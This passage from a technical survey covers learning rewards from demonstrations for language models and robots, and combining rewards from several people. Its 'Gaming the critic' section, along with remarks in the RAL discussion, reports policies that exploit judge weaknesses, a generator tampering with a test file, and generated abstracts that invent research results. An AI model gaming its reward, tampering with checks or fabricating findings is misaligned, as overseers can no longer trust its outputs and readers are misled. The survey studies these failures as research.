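Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, does not use the checker. Instead, one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it reasons about that answer and the reference answer, then either picks the one it judges to be the reference or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the reference, and the policy receives 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer by mistake.

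In the mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. At 70% confidence, the critic's expected reward from guessing is 0.7, which is more than it would get from a tie, but below 55% confidence it does better to declare a tie. Ties become more common as the policy improves, and they provide a steady reward where a guess would make it nearly random. In one run, about 70% of the critic's verdicts were ties after 150 training steps.

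The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the reference solutions. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, and the method used only their final answers. For poetry, the references were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote prompts to match them. The table shows accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and, for poetry, the percentage of cases in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one.

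| Task and model size | Fine-tuning on references | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | No checker exists |

RARO beat every alternative that did not use a checker. However, when a problem has a single right answer, seeing the reference makes the critic's task much easier, because it can call a tie whenever the two answers match. Poetry is therefore a better test of whether the method works where no checker exists. RARO's improvement on poetry was large, but GPT-5 was the judge, and it still chose the published poem most of the time.

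RARO's training depends on several safeguards. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without this store, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten, and the critic eventually called every comparison a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. The critic also collapsed into constant ties when it had to judge without reasoning first. When it saw one answer at a time instead of a pair, the policy's reward became very noisy. Even with the safeguards, rewards on the poetry task rose and fell repeatedly. On Countdown, RARO needed more steps than training with a checker. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

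### A separate judge

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), can match training with a checker. The judge is a separate language model, which can be much larger than the generator, the model being trained. It sees the question and one answer, but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability D that the answer is a reference. The generator's reward is D, which stays between 0 and 1, whereas AIRL's log-odds are unbounded and can make updates erratic. The judge is not updated while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, so that it does not get too far ahead of the generator.

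Three of the tasks had checkers, which the researchers used only to measure results. The generators were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters for multiplying four-digit numbers, 1.7 billion for a programming version of Countdown, and 8 billion for working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Fine-tuning on references | RAL, judge as large as the generator | RAL, larger judge | Training with a checker |
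|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown in code | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formula | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The larger judge had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. RAL did better than the checker on formulas, possibly because a checker gives no guidance when all the sampled answers are wrong, while a judge can still rate some wrong answers above others. Fine-tuning did better than both on formulas, presumably because the task requires little reasoning.

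The comparison favours RAL in some ways. Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the checker baselines, and its leads on the first two tasks are within the margins of error. The judge also received more information than the reference answers. Its multiplication prompt included the fact that the references were exact products, and its Countdown prompt included the rules and whether the generator had tampered with the test file. A capable model could check many answers using only these prompts. Even so, RAL needs less supervision than some related methods. VARL, for example, multiplies the judge's score by a checker's verdict, and R-AIRL needs demonstrations that include expert reasoning.

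The most realistic task was to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Biomedical scientists and doctoral students saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time with RAL, which is no better than guessing. The rate was 44% before training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models used as judges chose wrongly 35% of the time with RAL and at most 4% of the time with every alternative. Performance repeatedly dropped and recovered during training.

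Fooling readers is a questionable goal for a scientific text. The generator is given only a title, so it must invent any preliminary results it reports. One of its abstracts describes an experimental treatment that protected the kidneys of mice better than a leading drug candidate. The judge rewards such claims because real abstracts contain them, but it cannot check whether they are true. Bou and colleagues propose that future work give both models real research results.

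### Why the recovery theorem does not cover text

AIRL's recovery proof requires deterministic dynamics, which text has. It also requires shared predecessors to link all the states, directly or in a chain, and text does not meet this condition. Each text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. "The sky is blue" and "The sky is grey" are linked because both continue "The sky is", but neither is linked to "The sky is" itself or to any continuation of "The sky was".

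As a result, the error in the shaping part h is the same for all one-token continuations of a text s, but it can take a different value for each s. Call this value c(s), and write s⁻ for s without its last token. The error in the reward part g is then

g(s) − r(s) = c(s⁻) − γc(s)

Since c(s) can be any function, g can take any value on any unfinished text, and h will offset the change. Even perfect training on unlimited demonstrations would not determine g's values on unfinished text.

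Restricting g to the state does not help either. In a maze, the restriction works because a position does not record how the agent got there. A text records every action that produced it. The demonstrator's habits are therefore a valid state-only reward. If g(s) and h(s) both equal log π_E(last token of s | s⁻) / γ, the two-part score becomes

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = γh(s′) = log π_E(a | s)

AIRL reaches exactly this score at equilibrium. The split into g and h was meant to rule out this reward, but it does not do so for text.

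### When the ambiguity matters

In most current uses, this does little harm. The usual reason to remove shaping is that the dynamics might change, and appending a token always has the same effect. Without discounting, the maximum entropy model also gives a simple relation for a complete answer y to a prompt x:

log π_E(y | x) = R(y) − V(x)

R(y) is the total reward of the answer and V(x) is the soft value of the prompt. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore determines the reward of every complete answer up to one constant per prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The constant would matter only when comparing answers to different prompts.

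PARED, RARO and RAL score whole answers, which avoids the problem of dividing the reward between steps. The question is the only state and the answer is a single action.

The division does matter for search over partial solutions. AIRL-S ranks a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Suppose both steps of a solution score 1. Shaping can change these scores to 3 and −1, which leaves the total at 2 but lowers the solution's rank. AIRL-S does not split its score into g and h. Its log-odds are a sensible choice for search, unlike an arbitrary g, because they track the chance of success.

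The dynamics are also no longer fixed when someone else writes part of the text. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply, and when an agent searches the web, it includes the search results. Suppose support staff often open with a short question, and customers' replies help to solve the problem. The demonstrations fit a reward for solving problems, but they also fit a reward for asking short questions. If customers ignored questions, only a model trained on the reward for solving problems would learn to try something else. Replies are also unpredictable, so the proof's assumption of deterministic dynamics fails. None of the experiments described here tested a learned reward under such a change in dynamics.

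### Gaming the critic

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting a critic's mistakes instead of writing better answers, as happened in several of these experiments. RARO's policy cycled through tricks when the critic had no record of earlier ones. RAL's judge repeatedly lost accuracy when the generator found a new weakness, then recovered as it learned to recognise the trick. Wiliński and colleagues found a shortcut based on answer length, even though PARED's classifier receives only eight properties as input.

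Bou and colleagues defend the optimistic view that this contest improves the answers. Once the generator has matched the length and formatting of the references, those features no longer help the judge, which has to rely on deeper differences. The multiplication results support this. As the generator improved, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%, but the judge still tended to give lower scores to answers further from the right number. The argument holds only if the judge keeps learning and is capable enough to find the deeper differences. In the programming task, smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse.

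Bou and colleagues also tried a judge that does not learn, training a generator to write research abstracts that Claude Haiku 4.5, with its weights frozen, would mistake for real ones. They told Haiku in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed it a real one each time for comparison. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, almost all the abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as before training.

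Haiku was an off-the-shelf judge, so this does not show how a judge trained by RAL would perform if frozen. The direct test would be to train a new policy from scratch on the finished critic, which is called reoptimisation. The published experiments with AIRL-S, RARO and RAL do not include this test. They reuse a learned critic, if at all, to choose among answers that a model has already written. With RARO, a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. That gain is useful, but choosing among answers is a much weaker test than reoptimisation, because 16 answers rarely include anything unusual, while thousands of training steps can lead a policy to answers unlike any the critic has seen.

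There is also reason to expect the test to go badly. The critics in PARED, RARO and RAL have no separate term for the policy's own probabilities, so like GAIL's discriminator they measure only how the current policy differs from the references. If training succeeded completely, PARED's classifier and RAL's judge would output 1/2 for every answer and RARO's critic would always output a tie, leaving no signal to train a new policy on. In its present form, adversarial training for language models is therefore mainly a way to produce a better policy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their critic's preferences are hard to interpret and can change greatly between stages of training.

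## Learning rewards from several demonstrators and why they are hard to add up

The language model experiments treated their reference answers as the work of one demonstrator, although many different people wrote the poems and grant proposals. This is reasonable when everyone is trying to do much the same thing. If people want different things, a single reward fitted to all their behaviour may describe none of them. An AI system that acts for several people can instead learn a reward for each person and combine the rewards, usually as a weighted sum:

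R(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + …

AIRL and its extensions can learn r₁ and r₂, but they do not provide the weights for adding them. AIRL also leaves the scale and additive constant of each reward uncertain. This matters little when an agent serves one person, but it can change the result when rewards are added together.

### Labelled demonstrations

If each demonstration is labeled with the person who produced it, the simplest method is to run AIRL separately for each person. This requires many demonstrations from everyone, even though people's rewards usually have much in common. Multi-agent AIRL also learns several rewards, but each agent pursues its own, so the rewards don't have to be combined.

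Gleave and Habryka reduced the amount of data needed by assuming that most people's rewards lie close to the average. If θᵢ holds the reward parameters for person i and θ̄ is the average over everyone, their method fits each person's behaviour while keeping this penalty small:

(λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

The experiment used a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated demonstrator liked silver and was indifferent to gold, another had the opposite tastes, and a third liked both. The method received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. With two demonstrations from the remaining demonstrator, the method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Fitting that demonstrator's reward separately took at least 50 demonstrations even in the best run.

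Gleave and Habryka also pooled all the demonstrations and fitted one reward to them. This reward suited the demonstrator who liked both metals, because behaviour that collects either metal is nearly optimal for someone who likes both. For the other two demonstrators, even the best run did not produce a positive total. Pooling therefore implicitly weighs people against each other, and here it favoured the person with intermediate tastes.

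This success came from the older maximum entropy method, which solves small problems exactly. The penalty does not carry over well to AIRL's neural networks, because a small change to one parameter can alter the reward greatly while a large change to another barely affects it. Gleave and Habryka instead looked for a good starting network φ. They repeatedly picked a task, ran a few AIRL updates from φ, and moved φ partway towards the result. A new task should then need only a few more updates. This version failed on their two-flag driving task, where AIRL could not learn reliably even on its own.

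Another option is to learn the common part of people's rewards explicitly. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) separates a shared reward for how an agent should behave from the rewards for particular tasks. In its experiments, learning a meaningful shared reward required a variety of tasks. The shared part needs no weighing, so this approach could narrow the disagreement, but it doesn't show how to settle what remains.

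### Demonstrations without labels

Large sets of demonstrations often do not record which goal each demonstrator was pursuing. A learner then has to group the demonstrations by goal and infer the rewards at the same time. A common approach is to assign each demonstration to the reward that explains it best, refit each reward to the demonstrations assigned to it, and repeat.

Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, apply the idea to sorting onions. They saw workers on a farm's processing line sometimes pick up an onion and inspect it closely, and sometimes roll the onions on the table to see more of their surfaces, which was faster but less accurate. The method fits a maximum entropy model to each group of demonstrations and adds a term that favours few groups, so nobody has to choose the number in advance. In simulation, a robot learned both techniques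 from another robot and made few mistakes, though one of the two learned behaviours could still be improved.

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring hidden variables into AIRL itself. Their method, MH-AIRL, describes each demonstration by a task code C, which stays the same throughout, and a skill code Z, which can change at every step. The policy first chooses a skill and then an action that suits it. The discriminator has AIRL's usual form, but it also takes both codes as input. Since the demonstrations contain neither code, training alternates between two steps:

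1. Inference networks guess the task and skill codes for each demonstration.
2. The discriminator and policy learn from the demonstrations as if the guesses were correct, and the inference networks learn from the policy's own behaviour, for which the codes are known.

The policy also receives a bonus when the inference networks can recover the codes from its behaviour. Without this bonus, the policy could ignore the codes and do the same thing for every task.

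In one test, a robot in a simulated kitchen had to do four chores in one of 24 orders. In another, a four-legged robot had to reach different goals through intermediate points. People supplied the kitchen demonstrations. The table gives average scores on test tasks.

| Method | Kitchen | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 400.0 | 1593.2 |
| MH-AIRL | 352.6 | 1530.8 |
| Same design with GAIL in place of AIRL | 212.1 | 1064.8 |
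| MH-AIRL without the task code | 84.0 | 533.8 |

Without the task code, the learner could learn only an average policy for all the tasks, and its kitchen score fell by three-quarters. In another test, movement skills from one environment sped up learning in new mazes. These results concern policies and skills, and do not show whether the learned rewards could train a new policy from scratch.

Other methods divide the behaviour more finely. *oIRL* (2020) gives each skill its own AIRL discriminator and reward. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the demonstrator's intention change during a demonstration. A network estimates the probability of each intention at each step, and the method fits each intention's reward mainly to the steps where that intention is likely.

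Many of these methods need the number of groups as an input. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) point out that adversarial versions have another weakness, because their grouping depends on how well the policy imitates. If the policy never learns one kind of behaviour, the method has trouble identifying it as a separate group. Their alternative, CoMI-IRL, first groups demonstrations by how similar the movements look, then learns a reward for each group. It grouped behaviour and learned rewards better than an earlier adversarial method, Ess-InfoGAIL, without being given the number of groups.

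Grouping similar demonstrations does not necessarily group people by their values. The onion sorters used two techniques for the same purpose, so choosing between their "rewards" is a question of speed and accuracy. Two people with opposed values may also act alike in every recorded situation and end up in the same group. Arora and colleagues' method gives each group a "mixture weight", but this is only the share of demonstrations in that group. Even if workers roll the onions 80% of the time, rolling does not necessarily deserve four times the weight of careful inspection.

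### Separate records contain no weights

Suppose the learner has a perfect record of each person's behaviour and knows who made each choice. The first person's choices depend on r₁ and the second person's on r₂. Neither set of choices depends on the weights w₁ and w₂, so no amount of such data can reveal them.

An example from Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, shows how much this leaves open. An assistant has to book one of four flights. One reward subtracts 1 for each dollar and 9 for each hour, so it favours speed. Another subtracts 9 for each dollar and 1 for each hour, so it favours a low price. If w is the weight on the speed reward and 1 − w the weight on the price reward, the sum selects the following flights:

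| Weight on speed | Flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | $1, 9 hours |
| 0.13 to 0.59 | $2, 5 hours |
| 0.59 to 0.81 | $6, 2 hours |
| Above 0.81 | $9, 1 hour |

Every flight is the right choice for some weight. The flight that equal weights select depends on the units of the two rewards, so equal weights are not neutral. Doubling every number in the speed reward would not change its ranking of the four flights, but the equally weighted sum would then select the two-hour flight instead of the five-hour one.

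In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' version, both rewards describe the same traveller, Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually booked cheaper ones. Alice has a true preference, so at least one source is misleading. The standard way to combine evidence is to multiply the probabilities that each source gives to a possible reward. When the sources conflict, every reward gets a tiny probability from at least one of them, and the result can be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend treating a wide range of rewards as possible, including those that would select each of the four flights, and asking Alice before booking.

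Until it has an answer, the agent should avoid closing off options. Krasheninnikov and colleagues penalise an action by how much it is expected to reduce the agent's ability to pursue each possible reward, compared with doing nothing. If both sources agree on some behaviour, the agent can treat it as settled and act. Relying on agreement makes the agent more useful, but it offers no protection when both sources are wrong in the same way.

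If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two people who must travel together, they can both be correct. Better data about each person would make r₁ and r₂ more accurate but no more alike. A researcher could ask the travellers which compromise they prefer, but their answers would be a new kind of evidence, about the trade-off.

### Scale and consistency

A wrong guess about how reliably someone chooses only rescales their learned reward, which is harmless for one person. It matters in a sum. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write the maximum entropy model with a "rationality" parameter k:

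π(a | s) = exp(k(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

A person takes the better action more often as k increases, and nearly always when k is large. Doubling k and halving the reward leaves every choice probability the same. AIRL assumes that k is 1, so it learns the person's reward multiplied by their actual k.

Suppose the walker and a colleague decide to walk to work together. On his own, the colleague takes the main street on 99% of mornings. On her own, the walker goes by the café on 73%. The learned gap between the two routes is the log-odds of the choice:

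- for the colleague, log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 in favour of the street
- for the walker, log(0.73/0.27) = 1.0 in favour of the café

With equal weights, the street wins by 3.6. It would still win if three more people with the walker's habits joined them, since the café's total would then be 4.0. But he may follow a fixed routine and hardly care which way he goes, while she may love the river and often leave home half asleep. The learned rewards would be the same even then. Adding them gives more influence to people who behave consistently, regardless of how much the outcome matters to them.

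The scale of the inferred reward is especially unreliable for very consistent people. Someone who takes the street 99% of the time has a 37% chance of taking it on all 100 recorded mornings. The reward gap that best fits such a record is infinite. A neural network still produces a finite gap, but its size depends on how the developer regularised the network and when training stopped.

We could rescale each reward so that the gap between a person's best and worst outcomes is 1. This prevents the colleague's reward from dominating, but it also gives one person's mild preference about scenery the same weight as another's need to avoid stairs. Whether that is fair is a question about how to treat people, which we cannot settle from their demonstrations.

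### Constants and episode length

The unknown constant in AIRL's recovered reward matters only when the agent can finish early. Weighted sums make its effect harder to notice, because the combined constant changes with the weights. Suppose the first person's learned reward is 0.3 too high at every step and the second person's is 0.3 too low. The errors cancel with equal weights, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 they add up to 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18 per step. A cleaning robot that could finish after 10 steps then gains 7.2 in reward by continuing until step 50, so a developer who meant only to give the first person's wishes priority has also rewarded the robot for taking longer.

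The absorbing state described earlier would solve this, provided that each learned reward included its constant there too.

### Why shaping cancels in a sum

Potential shaping looks like an even bigger problem, since it can add any amount to the reward for a step. But a weighted sum of shaped rewards is just a shaped version of the weighted sum:

Σ wᵢ[rᵢ + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)] = Σ wᵢrᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = Σ wᵢΦᵢ

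By the shaping theorem, the best policy is therefore the same as for the true rewards.

In the earlier two-state example, the true reward was 1 in B and 0 in A, and the shaped version gave 9 for switching from A to B and −9 for switching back. Suppose a second person gets 1.5 per step in A and nothing in B, and both people have equal weight. Starting from A, staying there has the higher combined return, even though the shaped 9 is much larger than 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying returns 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15, while moving to B and staying there returns 9 + 1.5 = 10.5. Adding the two people's true rewards gives the same totals.

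This holds only if the environment stays the same or, when it changes, the shaping terms use the actual next state. The potential must also have the same value wherever an episode can end, or the agent will favour some endings over others.

Rescaling can also undo the cancellation. Dividing the shaped reward by its largest value, 9, would leave the first person with a ninth of their proper influence. Dividing by the return of their best policy would be no safer, because shaping changes that return too, from 10 to 0 when starting from B. Developers should therefore remove the shaping before putting several rewards on a common scale.

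### States that nobody demonstrated

Even with suitable weights and scales, the sum is reliable only if the individual rewards are accurate in the states the agent visits. AIRL learns each reward by comparing a demonstrator with a learner that increasingly resembles that demonstrator. An agent trained on the sum of two people's rewards may behave like neither person, and so may reach states where the learned rewards are inaccurate.

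Suppose an alley runs between the main street and the river. Neither the walker nor her colleague has used it, so no data constrain either network's value for it. With equal weights, the summed rewards are 4.6 for the street and 1.0 for the café route, measured relative to each person's less favoured option. If the two networks' values for the alley happen to be 2 and 3, it has the highest total, 5, even though both people might hate it.

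The same fault makes a single frozen reward unreliable for training a new policy. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) also found in *MORAL*, a paper on combining AIRL rewards, that performance fell when they retrained on the learned rewards. With one demonstrator, a new policy can at least succeed by returning to familiar states, but a policy that balances several people's wishes may have to leave those states. Adding more people does not always make the problem worse, because errors in separately trained networks sometimes cancel, but an optimiser tends to find the places where the errors do not cancel.

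Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, infers which rewards would explain behaviour that lies between the behaviours the two original rewards lead to in a known environment. Unlike averaging the numbers that make up the rewards, this takes account of what is possible in that environment. They tested the method in a small artificial environment with rewards built from known features, so they did not have to deal with a neural network's arbitrary values in unfamiliar states.

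### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Some compromises are out of reach even when every reward is exactly right. Suppose an agent has three possible policies, with these returns for two people:

| Policy | First person | Second person | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the first person | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Favour the second person | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Share | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The sharing policy is Pareto-optimal among the three, because switching to either of the others would make someone worse off. But a weighted sum never selects sharing, because the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is at least 5 for any weight w. As w passes 0.5, the agent switches from giving everything to one person to giving everything to the other. Peschl and colleagues use the term "convex coverage set" for the Pareto-optimal policies that some weighted sum can select.

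One can defend the weighted sum by letting the agent toss a fair coin between the two one-sided policies. Each person then gets 5 on average, which is more than a certain 4. If the same choice comes up every day, the agent can alternate between the policies, and both people receive about 5 a day. If the choice comes up only once, the coin toss leaves one of them with nothing. Whether the toss is better than a certain 4 each then depends on whether fairness applies to people's prospects or to what they end up with.

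A developer who cares about outcomes could use a different rule, such as maximising the worse-off person's return. This rule selects sharing, but it needs information that AIRL does not provide. Suppose an unknown constant raises the second person's return by 5 under every policy. The three pairs become (10, 5), (0, 15) and (4, 9), and the rule now selects the first person's policy, which has the highest minimum. A weighted sum would still rank the policies the same way, because the constant adds the same amount to all three. Weighted sums therefore suit learned rewards in this respect, even though they rule out some reasonable compromises.

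*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses ranking values in a strict order, so that a lower value matters only when policies tie on all the higher ones. This requires no weights, and the scale of each reward is irrelevant. However, even the smallest gain on the top value outweighs any loss on the others. Learned rewards are also noisy and almost never tie exactly, so without some margin for error, the lower values would hardly ever count.

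### Early methods with hand-set weights

Researchers began combining learned and programmed rewards before anyone used AIRL to do so. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* observes that this work usually involves an agent that must pursue a non-moral goal within ethical limits. Most of it did not try to weigh one person against another.

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted designers to be able to program a shopping robot without listing every courtesy it should observe. They assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so that records of people walking or shopping would reveal the general rules. Their method turns the records into a single "human policy" and adds a term to the robot's reward:

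- a penalty, when the robot is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take
- a bonus, when the robot is less likely than people to take an action that people almost always take
- nothing in other cases

The size of the term is the divergence between the two policies multiplied by a constant. The designer sets one constant for penalties and another for bonuses. "Ethics shaping" is meant to change which behaviour is best, so despite its name it is not potential shaping.

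In one test, a robot crossed a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk. The programmed reward covered only speed, but the room contained 16 babies, five of them crying. After training with the extra term, the robot avoided the quiet babies and comforted crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated people in the data did, because it planned its route. In a driving test, the method greatly reduced the number of cats the car hit without significantly increasing collisions. Wu and Lin generated all the "human" data with simple rules, and the driving program relied on 17 hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest car in each lane.

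Ethics shaping cannot represent disagreement. Its formula for the human policy assumes that each state has one right action and counts every recorded choice as evidence of which one. With Wu and Lin's confidence setting of 0.95, each extra vote multiplies the odds by 19. If 51 people take one of two actions and 49 take the other, the odds are 19² to 1, and the human policy takes the majority's action 99.7% of the time. Peschl and colleagues therefore class it as a single-expert method, although its data can come from many people.

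Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, kept the goal and the ethical limits separate for longer. They used Pac-Man, in which the player earns 10 points for each dot and 200 for eating a ghost. The player can eat ghosts only for a short time after swallowing a special capsule. The demonstrations came from a program that avoided eating ghosts and made a random move 3% of the time. From these, inverse reinforcement learning recovered a reward with a heavy penalty for eating ghosts. It used four hand-made features that exactly matched the game's scoring rules.

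They then trained one policy on the game's points and another on the learned reward. The points policy averaged 1,676 points per game. The constrained policy averaged 1,269, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts, and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. A third program, the orchestrator, chose at every step which of the two policies should move. It learned to make choices that scored well on

λ × (constraint reward) + (1 − λ) × (game reward)

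where both parts include the value of the next state. For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the constrained policy while any ghost was edible and the points policy the rest of the time. An observer can see which policy is in control at each moment, which was the main reason for combining policies rather than rewards. The drawback is that the agent can only ever do what one of the two policies would do. If one policy would turn left and the other right, it cannot go straight on.

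The designer sets λ by hand, and its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. Noothigattu and colleagues multiplied the learned reward by a constant so that its weights were about as large in total as the game's. This makes the penalty for eating a ghost roughly 930, against the game's 200 points. Counting immediate rewards alone, the two balance at a λ of about 0.18, close to the observed threshold. If the learned reward had been twice as large, they would have balanced at about 0.10, and an agent with a λ of 0.15 would have avoided eating ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested that future work might learn λ from demonstrations and use the differences between demonstrators.

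Both methods depended on hand-made features, which are hard to design for complex tasks. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed using AIRL to remove this limit. A neural network learns the norms from demonstrations, while the designer supplies the reward r₀ for the main goal. The policy maximises the expected total of

λ(f(s, a) − log π(a | s)) + (1 − λ)r₀(s, a)

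Peschl tested this in a simulated burning warehouse, where a robot had to spend time on a particular square, for instance to fight the fire. Lost workers wandered around, and the robot could save them by moving to them. In ten human demonstrations, the robot went to the workers and neglected its square. With λ = 0.1, the trained agent saved people and still performed its main task. The demonstrations did not have to show how to do that task, so this approach can use data from people who are good at following a norm but not at the job.

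Peschl's method keeps updating the discriminator while the agent trains, which avoids the problem of a frozen reward in unfamiliar states. But the agent is supposed to differ from the demonstrators, so training can never reach the equilibrium at which AIRL's reward is correct. If the robot spends half its time on the square and the demonstrators spent 1% of theirs there, the visit ratio adds log(0.01/0.5) = −3.9 to the best f on that square. The learned "norm" then includes a penalty for doing the main task, which the demonstrators never intended. A small λ reduces this penalty but also weakens the norm.

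Peschl also assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent with each other, and expected AIRL to learn an inaccurate reward if they were not. He left conflicting norms to later work, which became MORAL. This method learns a separate AIRL reward from each demonstrator and chooses their weights by asking someone to compare examples of behaviour.

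## Learning the weights from comparisons: the MORAL method

MORAL (multi-objective reinforced active learning) works in two stages. First, AIRL learns the separate rewards. The method then freezes them and trains a new agent on their weighted sum, while a person judges which of two runs is better. These answers only have to determine a few weights rather than a whole reward function, so a few dozen can be enough. Peschl's master's thesis, *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (2021), on which the paper by Peschl and colleagues is based, gives a longer account.

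### From demonstrations to weights

The method proceeds as follows.

1. Run AIRL separately on each person's demonstrations. This gives a score f and an imitation policy for each person. The developer can add a programmed reward for the agent's main task.
2. Divide each learned reward by the absolute value of the return that its own imitation policy earns, so that these returns are all about 1 in size.
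3. Start with a probability distribution over the weights w. All non-negative weights whose squares add up to at most 1 are equally likely.
4. Average the weights over this distribution, and train a policy with PPO on the rewards combined with these average weights.
5. Pick two of the policy's recent runs and ask which is better.
6. Use the answer to update the distribution, then return to step 4 and continue training the same policy.

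The update assumes that people choose the better run more often, but not always:

P(run 1 is better) = exp(w·R₁) / (exp(w·R₁) + exp(w·R₂))

R₁ lists run 1's total under each reward, and w·R₁ is the weighted sum of these totals. T-REX uses the same formula to fit an entire neural network, but here only w is unknown. Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability of each w by the probability of the person's answer under that w.

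Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and they are equally likely. Run 1 earns 3 under the first reward and 1 under the second, and run 2 earns the reverse. The first set of weights puts run 1 ahead by 1.2, so a person with those weights would choose it 77% of the time, while a person with the second set would choose it 23% of the time. If the person chooses run 1, the first set becomes 77% likely, and the average weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.66, 0.34).

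When any weights are possible, the distribution has no simple formula, so MORAL approximates it with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time on those that fit the answers well.

The agent trains on the average weights even when the weights are very uncertain. Before the first question, it behaves as if the person valued all the rewards equally, whereas the agent that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose would try to keep its options open. MORAL's approach is reasonable in a simulator, where early mistakes harm nobody.

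### Which runs to compare

A question is useful if either answer would make many of the possible weights less likely. MORAL scores each pair of runs by

min(E[1 − P(run 1 is better)], E[1 − P(run 2 is better)])

where the averages are over the current distribution of weights. It asks about the pair with the highest score. The quantity 1 − P is the share of a weight's probability that the answer would remove, before rescaling. Taking the smaller of the two averages ensures that the question is worth asking whichever way the person answers.

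This rule, called volume removal, has a serious flaw. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a pair of identical runs gets the highest possible score. Each answer has probability 1/2 whatever the weights, so both averages are 1/2. No pair can score higher, because the two averages always add up to 1. The informative pair in the example above also scores 1/2, so the rule can't distinguish it from a useless pair of identical runs.

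The rule also tends to produce questions that people find hard to answer. If a robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues instead choose questions by information gain, which favours pairs where the robot can't predict the answer but the person would be sure of it. Users in their study found these questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) makes the same two criticisms of volume removal.

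MORAL may avoid the problem with identical runs because its sampler replaces P(run 1 is better) with the simpler expression min(1, exp(w·R₁ − w·R₂)). If MORAL also uses this expression to score questions, identical runs score 0, the lowest possible value, and the pair in the example scores 0.35.

MORAL also chooses each question from a small set. It draws one random pair of runs before each policy update and keeps the best pair so far until the next question is due. If the agent neglects one of the goals in all its recent runs, no available question can reveal how much that goal matters.

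### What the combined policy minimises

Peschl and colleagues prove that training on a weighted sum of AIRL rewards produces a specific kind of compromise between the demonstrators. Let pᵢ(τ) be the distribution over paths that the maximum entropy model predicts for demonstrator i, with total reward Rᵢ(τ) and normalising constant Zᵢ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the agent's behaviour to this distribution is the average of log p_π(τ) − log pᵢ(τ) over the agent's own paths. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves

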